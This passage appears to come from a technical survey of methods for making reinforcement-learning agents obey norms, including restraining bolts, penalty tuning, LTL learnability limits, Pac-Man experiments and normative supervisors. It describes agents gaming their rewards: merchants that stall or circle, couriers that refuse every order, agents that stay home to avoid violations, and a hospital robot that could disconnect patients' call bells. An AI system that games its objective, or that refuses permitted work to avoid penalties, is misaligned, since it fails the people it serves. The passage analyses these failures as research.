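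On a map with room to walk in circles, the gap is much wider. A merchant that has reached the market with its ore can unload it for 100 points, which ends the rewards from the bolt. It can also walk in circles forever, obeying the norm at every step, for a total reward of r + 0.9r + 0.81r + … = 10r. If r is above 10, it never unloads. Neufeld and colleagues saw agents get stuck in cycles in their experiments, so the fault doesn't depend on the figures in their example.

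Giving the bolt's reward only once, at the end of the journey, would remove the incentive to stall, because waiting would only delay the reward. A single reward above 194.1 at step 10 would also be enough to protect the tree. But a single reward brings back the problem of the cycle path, because once the merchant has cut down one tree, it has lost the reward and has nothing more to lose by cutting down the rest. Rewarding the merchant only when the norm applies and it complies would create a different incentive, since it could collect rewards by standing next to trees and not cutting them. Neufeld and colleagues instead replaced the rewards for compliance with penalties for violations.

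### When every violation is avoidable

Some of these faults arise only when the agent can't avoid violations. Suppose the city builds a bridge over the cycle path, so that at least one policy satisfies the formula with probability 1. A robot that maximises this probability will take the bridge and commit no violations. The number of violations that route A would have caused no longer matters, and there is no tie at zero. A shield with an accurate model can also enforce the norm completely.

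The other faults remain. A courier that refuses every order already satisfies its formula with probability 1, so it gains nothing by accepting one. The merchant stalls even though it could easily leave the tree alone.

Even on the cycle path, the faults disappear only for a robot that has found a perfect policy. During training, the robot will sometimes end up on the path by accident, and for the rest of that run the formula gives it no reason to leave. After training, its policy may only approximate a perfect one, and how closely depends on how much the robot can learn from a limited number of trials.

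### What finite experience can guarantee

For ordinary discounted rewards, some algorithms have a guarantee called "probably approximately correct". The engineer chooses a tolerance ε and a failure rate δ. After a finite number of steps, which the algorithm can compute in advance, the learned policy is within ε of the best possible one with probability at least 1 − δ. The number of steps depends on ε, δ and the size of the environment, but not on the environment's transition probabilities, which the agent doesn't know.

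Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) proved in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* that an algorithm can give this guarantee about the probability of satisfying an LTL formula if and only if the formula is "finitary", which means that some fixed number of steps is always enough to determine whether it is true. The formula stopped ∧ X stopped is finitary because two steps determine whether it is true. G(red → stopped) is not finitary, because a car that has stopped at every red light so far may still run the next one. The compliance specifications for punctual, maintenance and achievement obligations all begin with G, and apart from trivial cases, none is finitary.

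The argument uses two environments that the agent can't tell apart. A robot in a lobby presses one of two buttons at every step. Each press of the correct button has probability p of opening the exit, in which case the robot leaves for good. Each press of the other button has the same probability of opening the door to a ward that the robot must never enter, in which case it rolls in. Otherwise nothing happens. A robot that always presses the correct button never enters the ward, so the violation is avoidable. But until a door opens, the robot has no evidence about which button is correct.

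The chance that a door opens at least once in N presses is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. With p equal to one in a million and N = 1,000, that is about 0.1%, so the robot will almost certainly have to guess. If it guesses wrong and keeps pressing, it will eventually enter the ward with probability 1. Longer training doesn't solve this, because for any N there is a smaller p that makes the evidence just as unlikely. *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (2021), written at the same time, also proved that no algorithm can give this guarantee for safety specifications in general.

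The theorem rules out one kind of guarantee in environments about which the agent knows nothing, but agents may still be able to learn such norms. Yang and colleagues sort the ways around the theorem into four groups: using formulas with a finite horizon, accepting an estimate of the policy's quality that may be worthless, making assumptions about the environment, and changing the objective.

For many norms, a finite horizon is enough. If the robot's shift lasts 200 steps, we can tell after 200 steps whether it has complied. With p at one in a million, even the wrong button would lead it into the ward on only 0.02% of shifts, so a robot that can't tell the buttons apart is still within a tolerance of 1%. But a robot that runs for years without a reset has a much longer horizon, and the guarantee for one shift doesn't cover it.

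Assumptions about the environment can also be modest. If the robot's engineers know that p is at least 0.01, 299 presses give them at least a 95% chance of seeing a door open. Hasanbeig and colleagues mention an earlier method that relies on knowing the smallest transition probability in this way. Someone may be able to measure that number for a machine in a factory, but for a car in traffic it might belong to an event that nobody has ever recorded.

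Yang and colleagues place the algorithm of Hasanbeig and colleagues in the last group, because its discounted reward matches the LTL objective exactly only in a limit that no training run can reach. Like a finite horizon, discounting makes learning easier because the distant future hardly counts. It also gives the robot less reason to avoid later violations than earlier ones.

Where the guarantee holds, it covers only the probability of compliance, not the number of violations. Suppose the best policy complies with certainty and ε is 0.01. A policy that complies in 99% of runs meets the standard even if it commits 10,000 violations in each of the others, which is 100 expected violations per run. A policy that complies in 98% of runs and commits one violation in each of the others fails the standard, although its expected number of violations per run is only 0.02.

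## Penalising each violation separately

If an agent incurs a penalty every time it violates a norm, a hundred violations cost it a hundred times as much as one. In 2024 Neufeld and colleagues rebuilt the restraining bolt on this idea. De Giacomo and colleagues' original bolt pays the agent a reward while a formula is true. The normative restraining bolt instead subtracts a penalty whenever a norm's violation specification becomes true. At each step the agent receives

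R(s, a) − (the sum of rᵢ over every norm i that it violates at this step)

where R is the agent's own reward and rᵢ is the penalty for norm i.

The idea goes back to the logician Anderson, who defined obligation in terms of violation. Anderson used the same special proposition for every kind of wrong, whereas the bolt has a separate penalty for each norm.

Penalising each violation separately removes the reason to stall. In the small example where the merchant did best by waiting among the bandits, obeying the ban on cutting wood is now worth 75.37 and waiting is worth −10.29. Cutting the tree is worth 143.04 − 0.656r, so any penalty r above 103.14 makes obedience the best policy. The penalty has no upper limit, because the agent gets no reward for simply spending time without breaking a rule.

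### Counting the second violation

A violation specification begins with F, so once it is true of a run it stays true. Without a reset, its automaton would remain in its final state and the agent would incur the penalty at every later step, whatever it did. Neufeld and colleagues therefore reset the automaton after each violation. It returns to its initial state for punctual and achievement obligations, and to the state it was in just before the violation for maintenance obligations, so that the maintenance obligation stays in force.

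If the delivery robot receives a penalty of r for each step on the cycle path, route A has an expected penalty of 90r and route B a penalty of r, so the robot takes route B. If it ends up on the path, each further step adds r to the penalty, so it has a reason to leave at the first gap in the kerb.

The reset for maintenance obligations fails when a violation occurs at the deadline. For example, under the norm "once the light is red, stay behind the line until it is green", a car might cross on red and still be over the line when the light turns green. Under the formula, that last step is also a violation, so the automaton returns to the state in which the duty is in force, although the duty has just ended. The car is then penalised at every step as it drives away, until it is next behind the line at a green light. Returning the automaton to its initial state whenever the deadline has arrived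 would fix this. None of the experiments with these bolts uses a maintenance obligation, so the mistake hasn't affected any published result.

Achievement obligations have a milder problem. The agent incurs one penalty when the deadline passes, whether it arrives a minute late or never, so a duty to arrive even after the deadline has to be a separate norm. A courier that must deliver five parcels under a single label also incurs only one penalty for delivering none of them, so each parcel needs its own label, like the data sets under the Privacy Act.

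### Exceptions that pay the penalty back

The bolt handles a strong permission by cancelling the penalty. The environmentally friendly merchant loses 100 points whenever it extracts wood from a tree. A second formula, the exception specification, becomes true when it extracts wood while carrying none, and pays 100 points back:

| Formula | Points |
|---|---|
| F(at_tree ∧ extract) | −100 |
| F(at_tree ∧ extract ∧ ¬has_wood) | +100 |

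The trained merchant extracted wood exactly once.

Cancelling a penalty works for one exception but not for two that overlap. Suppose a driver loses 100 points for passing a red light, and the exceptions for ambulances and for right turns each return 100. An ambulance that turns right on red then receives −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 points, so it could gain points by seeking out red lights. The engineer can avoid this by joining the exceptions with "or" in a single formula, but she has to work out by hand how they interact, including the effect of the sign that withdraws one of them. The synthesis algorithm used a theorem prover for this. The bolt has no prover, which also makes it much faster to train.

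### Five points and a hundred and twenty

A single formula led the pacifist merchant either to stay at home or to walk through both dangerous areas. Neufeld and colleagues give its ban on dangerous cells a penalty of 5 and its duty to unload when attacked a penalty of 120, which puts the merchant's options at each step in the right order:

| At this step the merchant is | Penalty |
|---|---|
| Outside the dangerous cells | 0 |
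| In a dangerous cell, and unloads if attacked | 5 |
| In a dangerous cell, under attack, and doesn't unload | 125 |

Unloading outside the market loses the goods, and the game itself imposes a further deduction, so the penalty for not unloading has to be large. The ban needs only a small penalty, because it just has to outweigh the extra resources on the dangerous route. The trained merchant unloaded in the first area, where it had no choice, and then avoided the second. Neufeld and colleagues note that it wouldn't have avoided the second area without the resets, since after its first violation it would have incurred the penalty whether or not it entered the second area.

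They configured this game to make the merchant keep moving towards the market, so the experiment doesn't show whether it would have stayed at home given the chance. They found the penalties of 5 and 120 by trial and error. A year later they computed the smallest penalties that produce this behaviour, 2.9 and 67.7, so the original values were a little under twice what was needed.

### A strict order of norms

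In the ordered normative restraining bolt, Neufeld and colleagues' 2025 version, the designer ranks the norms and an algorithm works out which penalties enforce the ranking, so the designer no longer has to guess them.

The agent treats each norm as a separate objective. It keeps one table of estimates for its own reward and, for each norm, a table of the expected discounted number of future violations. When it chooses an action, it multiplies each norm's estimate by that norm's weight (the penalty) and subtracts the results from its estimated reward. This is arithmetically the same as including the penalties in the reward, but it keeps a separate estimate of violations for each norm.

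The ranking works like alphabetical order. It first selects the policies with the lowest expected discounted number of violations of the most important norm. Among these, it selects those with the fewest violations of the next norm, and so on. The agent's own reward only breaks any remaining ties.

To find the penalties, the program first collects every policy that is optimal for at least one choice of penalties, a set known as the convex hull. It does this with convex hull value iteration, which resembles the ordinary method for computing a best policy but keeps a set of candidate values for each state instead of a single value. The program then picks the policy that the ranking requires and solves a linear program to find the smallest total penalty for which this policy beats every other policy in the set by a fixed margin.

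### Why the more important norm costs less

In the main test, the merchant's more important norm was to reach the market before sundown, and its less important one was to stay out of dangerous cells. Every route to the market crossed at least one dangerous area. When the merchant only had to stay out of dangerous cells, it circled near home until the episode ended. When both norms applied, it crossed the first dangerous area, avoided the second and arrived in time.

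The computed penalties were 15.5 for missing the deadline and 57.5 for entering a dangerous cell. It seems odd that the more important norm should have the smaller penalty, but a penalty measures how hard the agent has to be pushed, not how much the norm matters. A simplified version with three policies and no discounting shows how this comes about:

| Policy | Own reward | Deadlines missed | Dangerous cells | Total |
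|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay near home | 0 | 1 | 0 | −m |
| Safer route | 30 | 0 | 1 | 30 − d |
| Richer route | 70 | 0 | 2 | 70 − 2d |

Here m is the penalty for missing the deadline and d is the penalty for each dangerous cell. Under the ranking, the merchant should take the safer route. That route scores higher than the richer route if d is above 40, and higher than staying at home if m is above d − 30. The smallest penalties that work are therefore just over 40 for danger and just over 10 for the deadline. Going to market already earns the merchant 30 points, so the deadline penalty only has to offset the remaining 10 or so of the danger penalty.

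The penalties therefore enforce the ranking only for the rewards used to calculate them. If prices at the market fall and each route earns 20 points less, the safer route is worth about 10 − 40 = −30 and staying at home about −10. Although the ranking is the same, the merchant now stays at home and violates its most important norm, so someone has to recalculate the penalties.

For the two norms in this test, that calculation took about two and a half hours on one processor core and used just under 256 GB of memory. It needs so much because the convex hull, in the worst case, contains every policy that picks one action per state. With eight actions and only ten states, there are already 8¹⁰ such policies, more than a billion. Value iteration also needs the environment's transition probabilities, so somebody must have a model of the environment, which the agent itself learns without. The weights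 for the merchant's other norms were fairly trivial to work out.

In 2022, Neufeld combined a theorem prover with several techniques for learning multiple objectives, and reported that the method worked whatever the size of the punishment. But the prover couldn't handle deadlines.

### Switching a norm off

Each norm has its own table of estimates, so one can suspend a norm after training by multiplying its estimate by zero. In the test, the merchant was not allowed to extract wood, but a permission to take one piece came into force after 15 steps. The computed penalty was 88.1, and the permission returned the same amount. The merchant passed the first tree, extracted wood from a later one once the permission applied, and left the remaining trees alone.

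The method is less general than the test suggests. The formula that Neufeld and colleagues give uses only estimates for the policy that the agent learned with its norms in force. Suppose a robot is banned from a park, and a three-step path through the park would save it ten steps. When the ban is lifted, the robot at the gate compares going in with going round, but its estimate for going in is based on following its old policy afterwards, which leaves the park by the nearest exit. Going in therefore looks like a wasted step, and the robot goes round. The merchant didn't have this problem because extracting wood takes a single action, after which it carries on to the market as before. If removing a norm opens up a longer plan, the agent still needs to be retrained.

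### Pac-Man with a conscience

A table with an entry for every state and action soon becomes too large, and every added automaton multiplies its size. In 2026 Neufeld and colleagues therefore replaced the tables with neural networks, which they trained with two standard algorithms. A deep Q-network (DQN) estimates the value of each action, as Q-learning does, but uses a network to do so. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusts the probabilities of the actions directly, in small steps. In both cases the network receives 83 features of the game, such as the positions of the ghosts, and the current state of every norm's automaton.

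The game takes place in a maze of 5 × 18 cells with 55 food pellets, two power pellets and two ghosts that wander at random. A food pellet is worth 10 points, a ghost 200 and a win 500. Each step costs a point, and being caught costs 500. The experiments combine four norms:

- "Vegan" forbids eating ghosts.
- A permission allows eating the blue ghost. Together with "vegan" this makes the "vegetarian" norms.
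- "Hungry" requires Pac-Man to eat a ghost before its score reaches 100.
- "Penalty" requires Pac-Man to give up a turn after eating a ghost, which is a contrary-to-duty obligation.

Convex hull value iteration is not feasible here, so Neufeld and colleagues searched for penalties by trial. For each set of norms, they ran 100 trials with penalties between 50 and 5,000, training five policies per trial and testing each policy in 1,000 games. The larger sets needed 20 million training steps per policy, which takes about five hours on one processor core, so a search for one such set takes roughly 2,500 core-hours. They then trained 20 new policies with the chosen penalties so that a lucky trial would not inflate the results.

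| Norms | Algorithm | Deadlines missed | Ghosts eaten per game | Games won | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | DQN | 65% | 3.71 | 84% | 1,490 |
| None | PPO | 73% | 3.64 | 85% | 1,498 |
| Vegan | DQN | – | 0.009 | 93% | 869 |
| Vegan | PPO | – | 0.005 | 89% | 839 |
| Hungry | DQN | 12% | – | 82% | 1,438 |
| Hungry | PPO | 6% | – | 83% | 1,441 |
| Hungry and vegan | DQN | 41% | 0.09 | 18% | 44 |
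| Hungry and vegan | PPO | 4% | 1.03 | 82% | 909 |

The vegan agents almost never eat a ghost. Their scores are more than 600 points lower than those of agents without norms because they give up the points from eating ghosts, which are worth over 700 per game to an agent without norms. They recover a little of that by winning more often. They also violated the norm less often than two competing methods, whose published results on the same norm were 0.06 and 0.19 violations per game. Those methods need an abstract model of the game but used less training.

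The algorithms differ on the two norms that conflict. The PPO agent usually stops after one ghost, although it eats more than one in 5.6% of games. The DQN agent fails badly, eating a ghost in at most 9% of its games and missing the deadline in 41%. In the other half, it neither eats a ghost nor reaches 100 points. It could be doing that deliberately to satisfy both norms, as a single joint formula would encourage it to, or it could just be getting caught early. We can't tell which from the published averages.

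The norms are probably not the cause. When Neufeld and colleagues added the duty to give up a turn, the DQN agent won 77% of its games and missed only 12% of the deadlines. They had also tuned the penalties for the conflicting pair with PPO and then reused them for DQN. Penalties determine which policy would be best, but a given algorithm may not find that policy. PPO had its own weakness with the vegetarian norms, eating only 0.73 blue ghosts per game against 1.90 for DQN, although both were allowed to eat them. Neufeld and colleagues suspect that PPO had trouble using the features they chose to tell the ghosts apart.

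DQN agents trained on images of the game learned the vegan norm very well, with 0.0009 violations per game. They learned the vegetarian norms less well, because frightened ghosts turn pale and their colours become hard to distinguish. Training on images failed with "hungry" and "vegan" together. The penalty for missing the deadline comes long after Pac-Man should have eaten a ghost, and by then the agent has learned that eating ghosts is also penalised.

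Moving to neural networks also removed the ability to switch off a single norm after training. The standard software used for the 2026 agents doesn't support separate objectives, so these agents again add all penalties into one reward.

### Staying in the garage

The ordered bolt enforces a strict ranking, which is why the self-driving car stays in its garage. Better algorithms for finding penalties would enforce that ranking more reliably, so the car would still stay there.

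Neufeld and colleagues relaxed the ranking for Pac-Man. To compare policies during the search, they converted each norm's violations into a compliance rate between 0 and 1, multiplied each rate by a power of a number b, and added the results to the average score, expressed as a fraction of the maximum. With b = 10, the score has a weight of 1, the vegetarian norms 10 and "hungry" 100. As b increases, this approaches a strict ranking. In their tests with larger values of b, the agent missed only slightly fewer deadlines but ate many more forbidden ghosts.

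With b = 10, a rise of one percentage point in missed deadlines is acceptable if it lowers the violation rate for the vegetarian norms by more than ten points. The two power pellets let Pac-Man eat the orange ghost at most twice per game, so one missed deadline counts as much as 20 orange ghosts. With four power pellets, it would count as much as 40, because each ghost would be a smaller share of the possible violations. It's hard to see why a ghost should matter less in a maze with more pellets. This happens because the measure divides by the maximum number of violations. A designer could divide by a fixed number instead, but her choice would still determine how many violations of one norm count as much as one violation of another.

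She can't avoid doing so, as the two cars from the discussion of secondary duties show. One scrapes a parked car on 10% of its trips and drives off without leaving a note. The other scrapes one on 15% of its trips but always leaves a note. If a scrape has a penalty of s and leaving no note a penalty of n, the expected penalties per trip are 0.1(s + n) and 0.15s, so the car that leaves notes is better if s is less than twice n. Full and weak compliance gave opposite answers about which car is better. The penalties give one answer, but only because somebody has decided how bad it is to drive off.

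The search for penalties can also miss good ones. With the penalties it selected for the combination of "hungry" and the vegetarian norms, the DQN agent missed 17% of deadlines and ate 0.21 forbidden ghosts per game. With an alternative set, the agent missed 8% and ate 0.05 per game, and its score was only about 40 points lower, so the alternative was better by the designers' own measure.

### Paying to break a rule

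An agent that adds penalties to its reward will violate a norm whenever the violation earns more than the penalty. For some norms this is acceptable. Suppose a courier earns 10 points per order, keeps each promise with probability 0.95 and loses 100 points when it breaks one. The expected penalty per order is 5 points, so the courier accepts orders. If the penalty were more than 200 points, it would go back to refusing every order.

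Nobody wants the agent to do this sum for a ban on killing. If the penalty is higher than any reward the agent could gain, it will never choose an action sure to violate the ban when it has an alternative. But it will still risk a violation for enough reward. At 5,000 points, the largest penalty in the Pac-Man search, a 1% risk of a violation lowers the expected score by 50 points, which is what five food pellets are worth.

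Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue generally against fixed penalties for non-negotiable requirements. One of their objections is that lowering a penalty relaxes the requirement but looks like routine tuning. Neufeld and colleagues do tune the penalties in their search, but they openly state what they are tuning them for.

Another complaint is that some solutions aren't optimal under any fixed penalty. Suppose a hospital robot may enter a quiet ward at most once per shift. It earns nothing if it never enters, 40 points if it enters once and 100 if it enters twice. With a penalty of r per entry, entering once is best only if r is below 40 and above 60, which is impossible. A temporal formula can avoid this problem by including the limit. If the violation specification is F(enter ∧ X F enter), the robot incurs a penalty only for the second entry, and any r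 above 60 makes entering once the best choice. This doesn't work for a limit on risk, such as "below 1% of shifts", because no formula about a single run can express one.

For such limits, Ramirez and colleagues recommend stating the permitted level and letting the penalty adjust during training, rising while the agent is over the limit and falling while it is under. They accept that fixed penalties may suit quantities that are matters of preference, and that constrained problems can be hard to solve. Norm conflicts are a particular problem for their approach, because the penalties will keep rising if no policy can stay within every limit.

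### Fewer violations, on average and discounted

AIhub's *#IJCAI2025 distinguished paper* (2025), a plain-language account of the award-winning paper on the ordered bolt, says that an agent that behaves optimally will violate its norms as little as possible. The theorem behind this claim covers only the expected discounted number of violations.

Because the number is an expectation, an agent that commits 100 violations in one run out of a hundred scores the same as one that commits a single violation in every run. The number is also discounted. With γ = 0.9, a violation 20 steps from now counts about 0.12 times as much as one now, so an agent that has to choose between one violation now and three violations 20 steps later will choose the three.

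Penalties also do not rule out violations that bring the agent no benefit. The search produced a penalty of 1,637 for the vegan norm, eight times the points for eating a ghost, yet the DQN agent still ate a ghost in about one game in 110. The agent may have learned imperfectly, or a ghost may have moved into it.

An agent also has to violate a norm before it can learn from the penalty. Scheutz and Little, in *Using Simple Deontic Constraints for Fast Norm-Conforming Reinforcement Learning*, point out that agents which learn norms through rewards typically break them during training, because they don't yet know what is forbidden. Their own agent first watches others shop in a simulated supermarket. It treats an action as obligatory if it has seen no alternative in that situation, and it treats every action it hasn't seen as forbidden. It then learns the task without violating a norm. This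 method depends on flawless demonstrators and on actions that always succeed, so it wouldn't work for a car on ice. Violations during training do no harm in Pac-Man, but a real car would have to learn in a simulator, and its behaviour would then depend on how closely the simulator matches the road.

Nor does a penalty for ignoring patients' bells, however large, stop a hospital robot from disconnecting them.

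In the conclusion of the 2026 paper, Neufeld and colleagues acknowledge that they assume accurate labels. If a program had to recognise the labels in images, it would sometimes report a violation that hadn't happened or miss one that had, and the resulting penalties would slow training and make the policies worse. They also say that their search takes a lot of computation. Their experiments have so far used sets of at most three norms. They expect the search to work with more, perhaps with a modest increase in the number of trials, and name driving as a future test.

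## Reasoning about norms while the agent runs

Restraining bolts don't use a theorem prover. Another approach is to keep the norms as rules and run a prover on them at each step while the agent acts or trains. The normative supervisor, which guided the pacifist merchant along the intended path, works this way.

### The normative supervisor

At every step, the supervisor turns the labels of the current state into facts and combines them with the norms, which an engineer has written as rules of defeasible deontic logic. It adds rules under which the agent can take only one action at a time, so an obligation to do one thing forbids everything else. Then it goes through three steps:

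1. If the prover derives that some action is obligatory, the supervisor leaves the agent only that action.
2. Otherwise it removes every action that the prover finds to be forbidden.
3. If no action is left, it counts the applicable rules that each action conflicts with, and leaves the agent the actions with the fewest conflicts.

The agent then picks the remaining action with the highest estimated reward.

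In one of Neufeld's experiments, Pac-Man must be benevolent. Eating a person counts as not being benevolent, eating the blue ghost counts as eating a person, and moving into a frightened ghost's cell counts as eating the ghost. If a frightened blue ghost is directly north of Pac-Man, the prover derives from these definitions that moving north is forbidden, but Pac-Man can still move in any other direction.

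In the first version, definitions caused trouble when the norm was an obligation. A ban on an action extends to everything that counts as that action. If breaking traffic law is forbidden and jaywalking counts as breaking it, then jaywalking is forbidden. Obligations don't extend this way. Suppose a merchant under attack must negotiate, and both unloading its goods and singing count as negotiating. If the obligation extended to both actions, the merchant would be obliged to do each, and since it can do only one thing at a time, each obligation would forbid the other action. The printed synthesis algorithm had much the same trouble with the merchant that could unload or pay in gold.

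The 2024 version of the supervisor solves this by adding the agent's action to the facts before it runs the prover. The prover then derives that the merchant negotiates from the fact that it sings, so the obligation is met. The supervisor now has to run the prover once for each action in a state to compare them all.

### No view of the road ahead

A single run of the prover is cheap, but an agent may take millions of steps, and each one needs at least one run.

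The supervisor also doesn't look ahead. Neufeld gives the example of a self-driving car whose route leads along a private road that it may not enter. The supervisor stops the car only at the entrance, and the car has to turn back, although it could have taken a different route from the start. If the road leading there is one-way, the car must either trespass or reverse illegally.

A supervised agent can also perform badly because it was trained without the restrictions. Neufeld tested this on a miniature Pac-Man game with one ghost on a 5 × 3 grid. Without norms, the trained agent won 68.5% of its games. When the supervisor stopped the same kind of agent from eating the ghost, it won 46.6%, and its average score fell from 442 to 25.

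### Training on the prover's verdicts

Norm-guided training uses the prover's verdicts as a second reward. The agent receives −1 for each action that breaks a norm, and it keeps separate estimates for these penalties and for the game's rewards. It first selects the actions with the best norm estimate, then chooses among them by their game estimate. The size of the penalty makes no difference, because doubling every penalty doubles all the norm estimates and leaves their order unchanged.

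In the miniature game, the agent trained for 9,000 games and then played 1,000 test games:

| Agent | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| No norms | 68.5% | 442 | 0.851 |
| Supervisor only | 46.6% | 25 | 0 |
| Norm-guided training only | 82.0% | 434 | 0.142 |
| Both | 86.3% | 448 | 0.001 |

The agent learned in training to plan around the ban, but it still ate a ghost in about one game in seven. With the supervisor added, it ate one ghost in 1,000 games, when it collided with the ghost just as it swallowed the power pellet. Neufeld concludes that the two methods work best together.

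The evidence from a larger maze with two ghosts is weaker. In 1,000 games, the supervised agent ate 43 ghosts, the norm-guided agent ate 34, and the agent that used both methods ate 21. Neufeld concludes from the first two figures that training is more effective than supervision, because a trained agent can learn not to get trapped between two frightened ghosts. That may be right, but the difference of nine ghosts could be due to chance.

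In the larger Pac-Man maze, the norm-guided agent had to combine its two estimates in a weighted sum, because the version that put the norms strictly first stayed in its starting cell, where it could not break any.

The same experiments show an advantage of keeping the rules available at run time. When Neufeld added a permission to eat the blue ghost, the supervisor stopped removing moves that did so, and the supervised agent ate 0.831 blue ghosts per game and no orange ones. The norm-guided agent kept avoiding both ghosts. Its input was a few numerical features of the maze, one of which counted nearby ghosts regardless of colour, so it could not learn to treat them differently. Neufeld had to split that feature in two and retrain the agent, which then ate 0.813 blue ghosts and 0.020 orange ones per game.

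### Counting violations

The first form of norm-guided training couldn't handle contrary-to-duty obligations. The pacifist merchant trained this way took the right route but fought the bandits instead of negotiating. It had already broken a norm by being in a dangerous cell, so it received −1 whether it fought or negotiated, and fighting was more profitable.

Violation counting, an addition from 2024, also records how many norms each action breaks. For the pacifist merchant, the counts are:

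| Labels that are true | If it unloads | If it does anything else |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| attacked | 0 | 0 |
| at_danger | 1 | 1 |
| at_danger and attacked | 1 | 2 |

A compliance specification would have to mark everything in the last two rows as a failure, but the last row here still distinguishes unloading from fighting. The agent first selects the actions with the fewest expected violations in the long run, then narrows these to the ones that break the fewest norms now, and finally picks the most rewarding of those. The merchant trained this way unloaded in the first dangerous area and avoided the second.

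On a second map, a merchant that avoided the second dangerous area would later have to pass through two others. The trained merchant entered the second area, breaking the ban one more time instead of two. A supervisor that considers only the present step would have kept it out of that area.

However, the long-run estimate still gives −1 for each step with a violation, no matter how many norms the agent breaks at that step. The merchant unloads only because fighting and unloading tie on this estimate, as both end the attack in one step. If negotiating took two steps in the dangerous cell and fighting took one, fighting would have the better estimate and the merchant would fight, regardless of how many norms that broke.

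All violations also count the same. This is enough when two patients call the nurse robot at once, because going to one patient leaves one duty unmet and staying at the charging point leaves two. But if one patient has a cardiac arrest and the other wants a glass of water, the count is the same whichever patient the robot goes to. Weighted violations, which could handle such cases, were still future work in 2024.

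### Calculating the verdicts in advance

The prover always returns the same answer for the same labels and action, so most of its runs during training are redundant. To avoid them, the 2024 work also introduced a "normative filter", a table of violation counts like the one above, which a program fills in before training. The pacifist norms mention only two labels, so with eight actions the prover has to run only 32 times. Building the filter took about half a second and reduced training time by more than 99%.

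This is almost the procedure of the synthesis algorithm, which also goes through every set of labels. Its complexity is the same exponential, multiplied by the number of actions, and can be reduced in the same way, by leaving out labels that no norm mentions. The main difference is that the filter stores a number where the formula stores a verdict. So for norms about a single step, the verdict on which states break the rules is the same whether the prover runs beforehand or while the agent acts.

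The formula does not preserve the rules themselves. A supervisor that runs alongside the agent can produce a report of each violation, listing the facts, the norms, the available actions and the least bad of them. With the filter, an engineer can get nearly the same report by turning the prover back on whenever the count is above zero. The report explains why the action was wrong but not why a trained agent chose it, because the agent's estimates retain no information about individual norms.

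Like the synthesis algorithm, neither version can handle deadlines. An engineer could supply the missing memory with an automaton and pass its state to the prover as a label, such as "has left home and not yet reached the market". A rule could then require the agent to be at the market when that label is true and the sun is about to set. But the engineer would have to build an automaton for each such norm by hand, and the prover would reason only about the label, not about time.

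### Repairing a trained policy

Another approach leaves the trained policy mostly alone and corrects only the decisions that lead to violations. Neufeld and colleagues describe two versions, by Adam and Eiter (2025) and by Lopez-Miguel and colleagues (2025). Both treat the repair as a planning problem, in which the goal is to find a course of action that complies with the norms and differs as little as possible from what the agent would have done. They solve it with answer-set programming, where a solver finds solutions to a problem described in logical rules. (Hatschka and colleagues' weak constraints are also a form of answer-set programming.) Adam and Eiter worked with tables of estimates, as in ordinary Q-learning. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues extended the method to neural networks and also built the repairs into the policies.

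Suppose a delivery robot's usual route crosses a park that it must stay out of while the park is closed. A planner can foresee that the robot will arrive too late and route it around the park, which a supervisor at the gate can't do. The rest of the policy, which may have taken days to train, stays the same.

However, changing few decisions can still mean losing a lot. If going round the park changes three decisions and waiting at the gate until morning changes one, a planner that only counts changes will make the robot wait.

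The planner also needs an abstract model of the environment, a simplified description of what each action does. If the model leaves out that a side gate is locked at night, the repaired route may lead to that gate. According to Neufeld and colleagues, both methods handle only maintenance obligations, which include the park rule but not a duty to deliver something before a deadline.

### Stakeholders who disagree

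The supervisor relies on norms and exceptions that somebody has already settled. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* addresses cases where the people affected by an agent disagree about the exceptions. In its system, each stakeholder has an "avatar", a small set of rules that generates that stakeholder's arguments from the facts of a state. Arguments can attack one another, and they can also attack the norm under discussion, which the system treats as an argument.

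One of the thesis's examples is a ban on stopping on the road, with a taxi company and the police as stakeholders:

| Argument | Whose | What it attacks |
|---|---|---|
| The vehicle is a taxi | Taxi company | The ban on stopping |
| The taxi is not in service | Taxi company | The exception for taxis |
| There is a parking spot nearby | Police | The exception for taxis |
| This is a high-speed road | Police | The exception for taxis |

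A program settles whether the ban applies by accepting every argument that nothing attacks, rejecting the arguments that these attack, and repeating this with what remains. If a taxi in service stops on an ordinary road next to a car park, nothing attacks the argument about parking, so the program accepts it. The program then rejects the exception for taxis, which that argument attacks, and the ban stands. If two arguments attack each other, the program uses a ranking of the stakeholders to choose between them. If the ranking doesn't settle the conflict, the norm doesn't apply.

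The calculation is fast. For a graph of 2,000 arguments and 13,000 attacks, it took an average of 6 milliseconds.

The result for any one norm depends only on the facts of the state, so one could also write it as a compliance specification:

G((on_road ∧ (¬taxi ∨ ¬in_service ∨ parking_near ∨ fast_road)) → ¬stop)

Any norm the agent can follow by using the arguments could therefore also be captured by a formula. But the arguments make it easier to see where each condition came from, and the police can add an exception to the exception without rewriting anyone else's rules.

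The designer still has to supply the norms, and someone has to write the avatars. To reduce this work, the thesis adds an algorithm that extracts exceptions to a known norm from behavioural data. Its accuracy tests use standard classification datasets, so they measure how well the algorithm predicts categories. Recovering the exceptions that drivers or courts recognise may be harder.

The avatars decide only whether each norm applies. If two norms apply and the agent can't obey both, it has to learn how to handle the conflict. It receives −1 for each norm it violates. As in norm-guided training, it keeps one set of estimates for violations and another for its task, and it minimises expected violations first. The thesis mentions that a designer could give the norms different weights, or report each norm's violations separately and rank them.

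The avatars take part only in training and judge each action by its outcome. The designer can remove them after training, which keeps the stakeholders' reasoning private. They can be reconnected to investigate an accident. Without its avatars, an agent can't account for a new norm, but an operator can switch a familiar one on or off. The agent learns to respond to the switch because its state includes the operator's setting, which changes at random during training.

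### The taxi that waited for evening

*What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* tests the system on a 10 × 10 grid, where a taxi must pick up a passenger and drive to a building. It may not drive on the pavement, speed, or stop on the road, with exceptions like those above. One passenger waits on the road and another at a parking spot, which reduces the taxi's reward. Training took two million steps, or about ten minutes on a laptop processor.

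In the first version, the taxi learned to avoid violations and earned 77 of the 79 points possible without any. It lost the other two because it couldn't tell when morning was about to end. Another version imitated an operator's intervention by sometimes keeping the ban on speeding in force when an exception would have lifted it. The taxi complied in the observed runs that the thesis reports.

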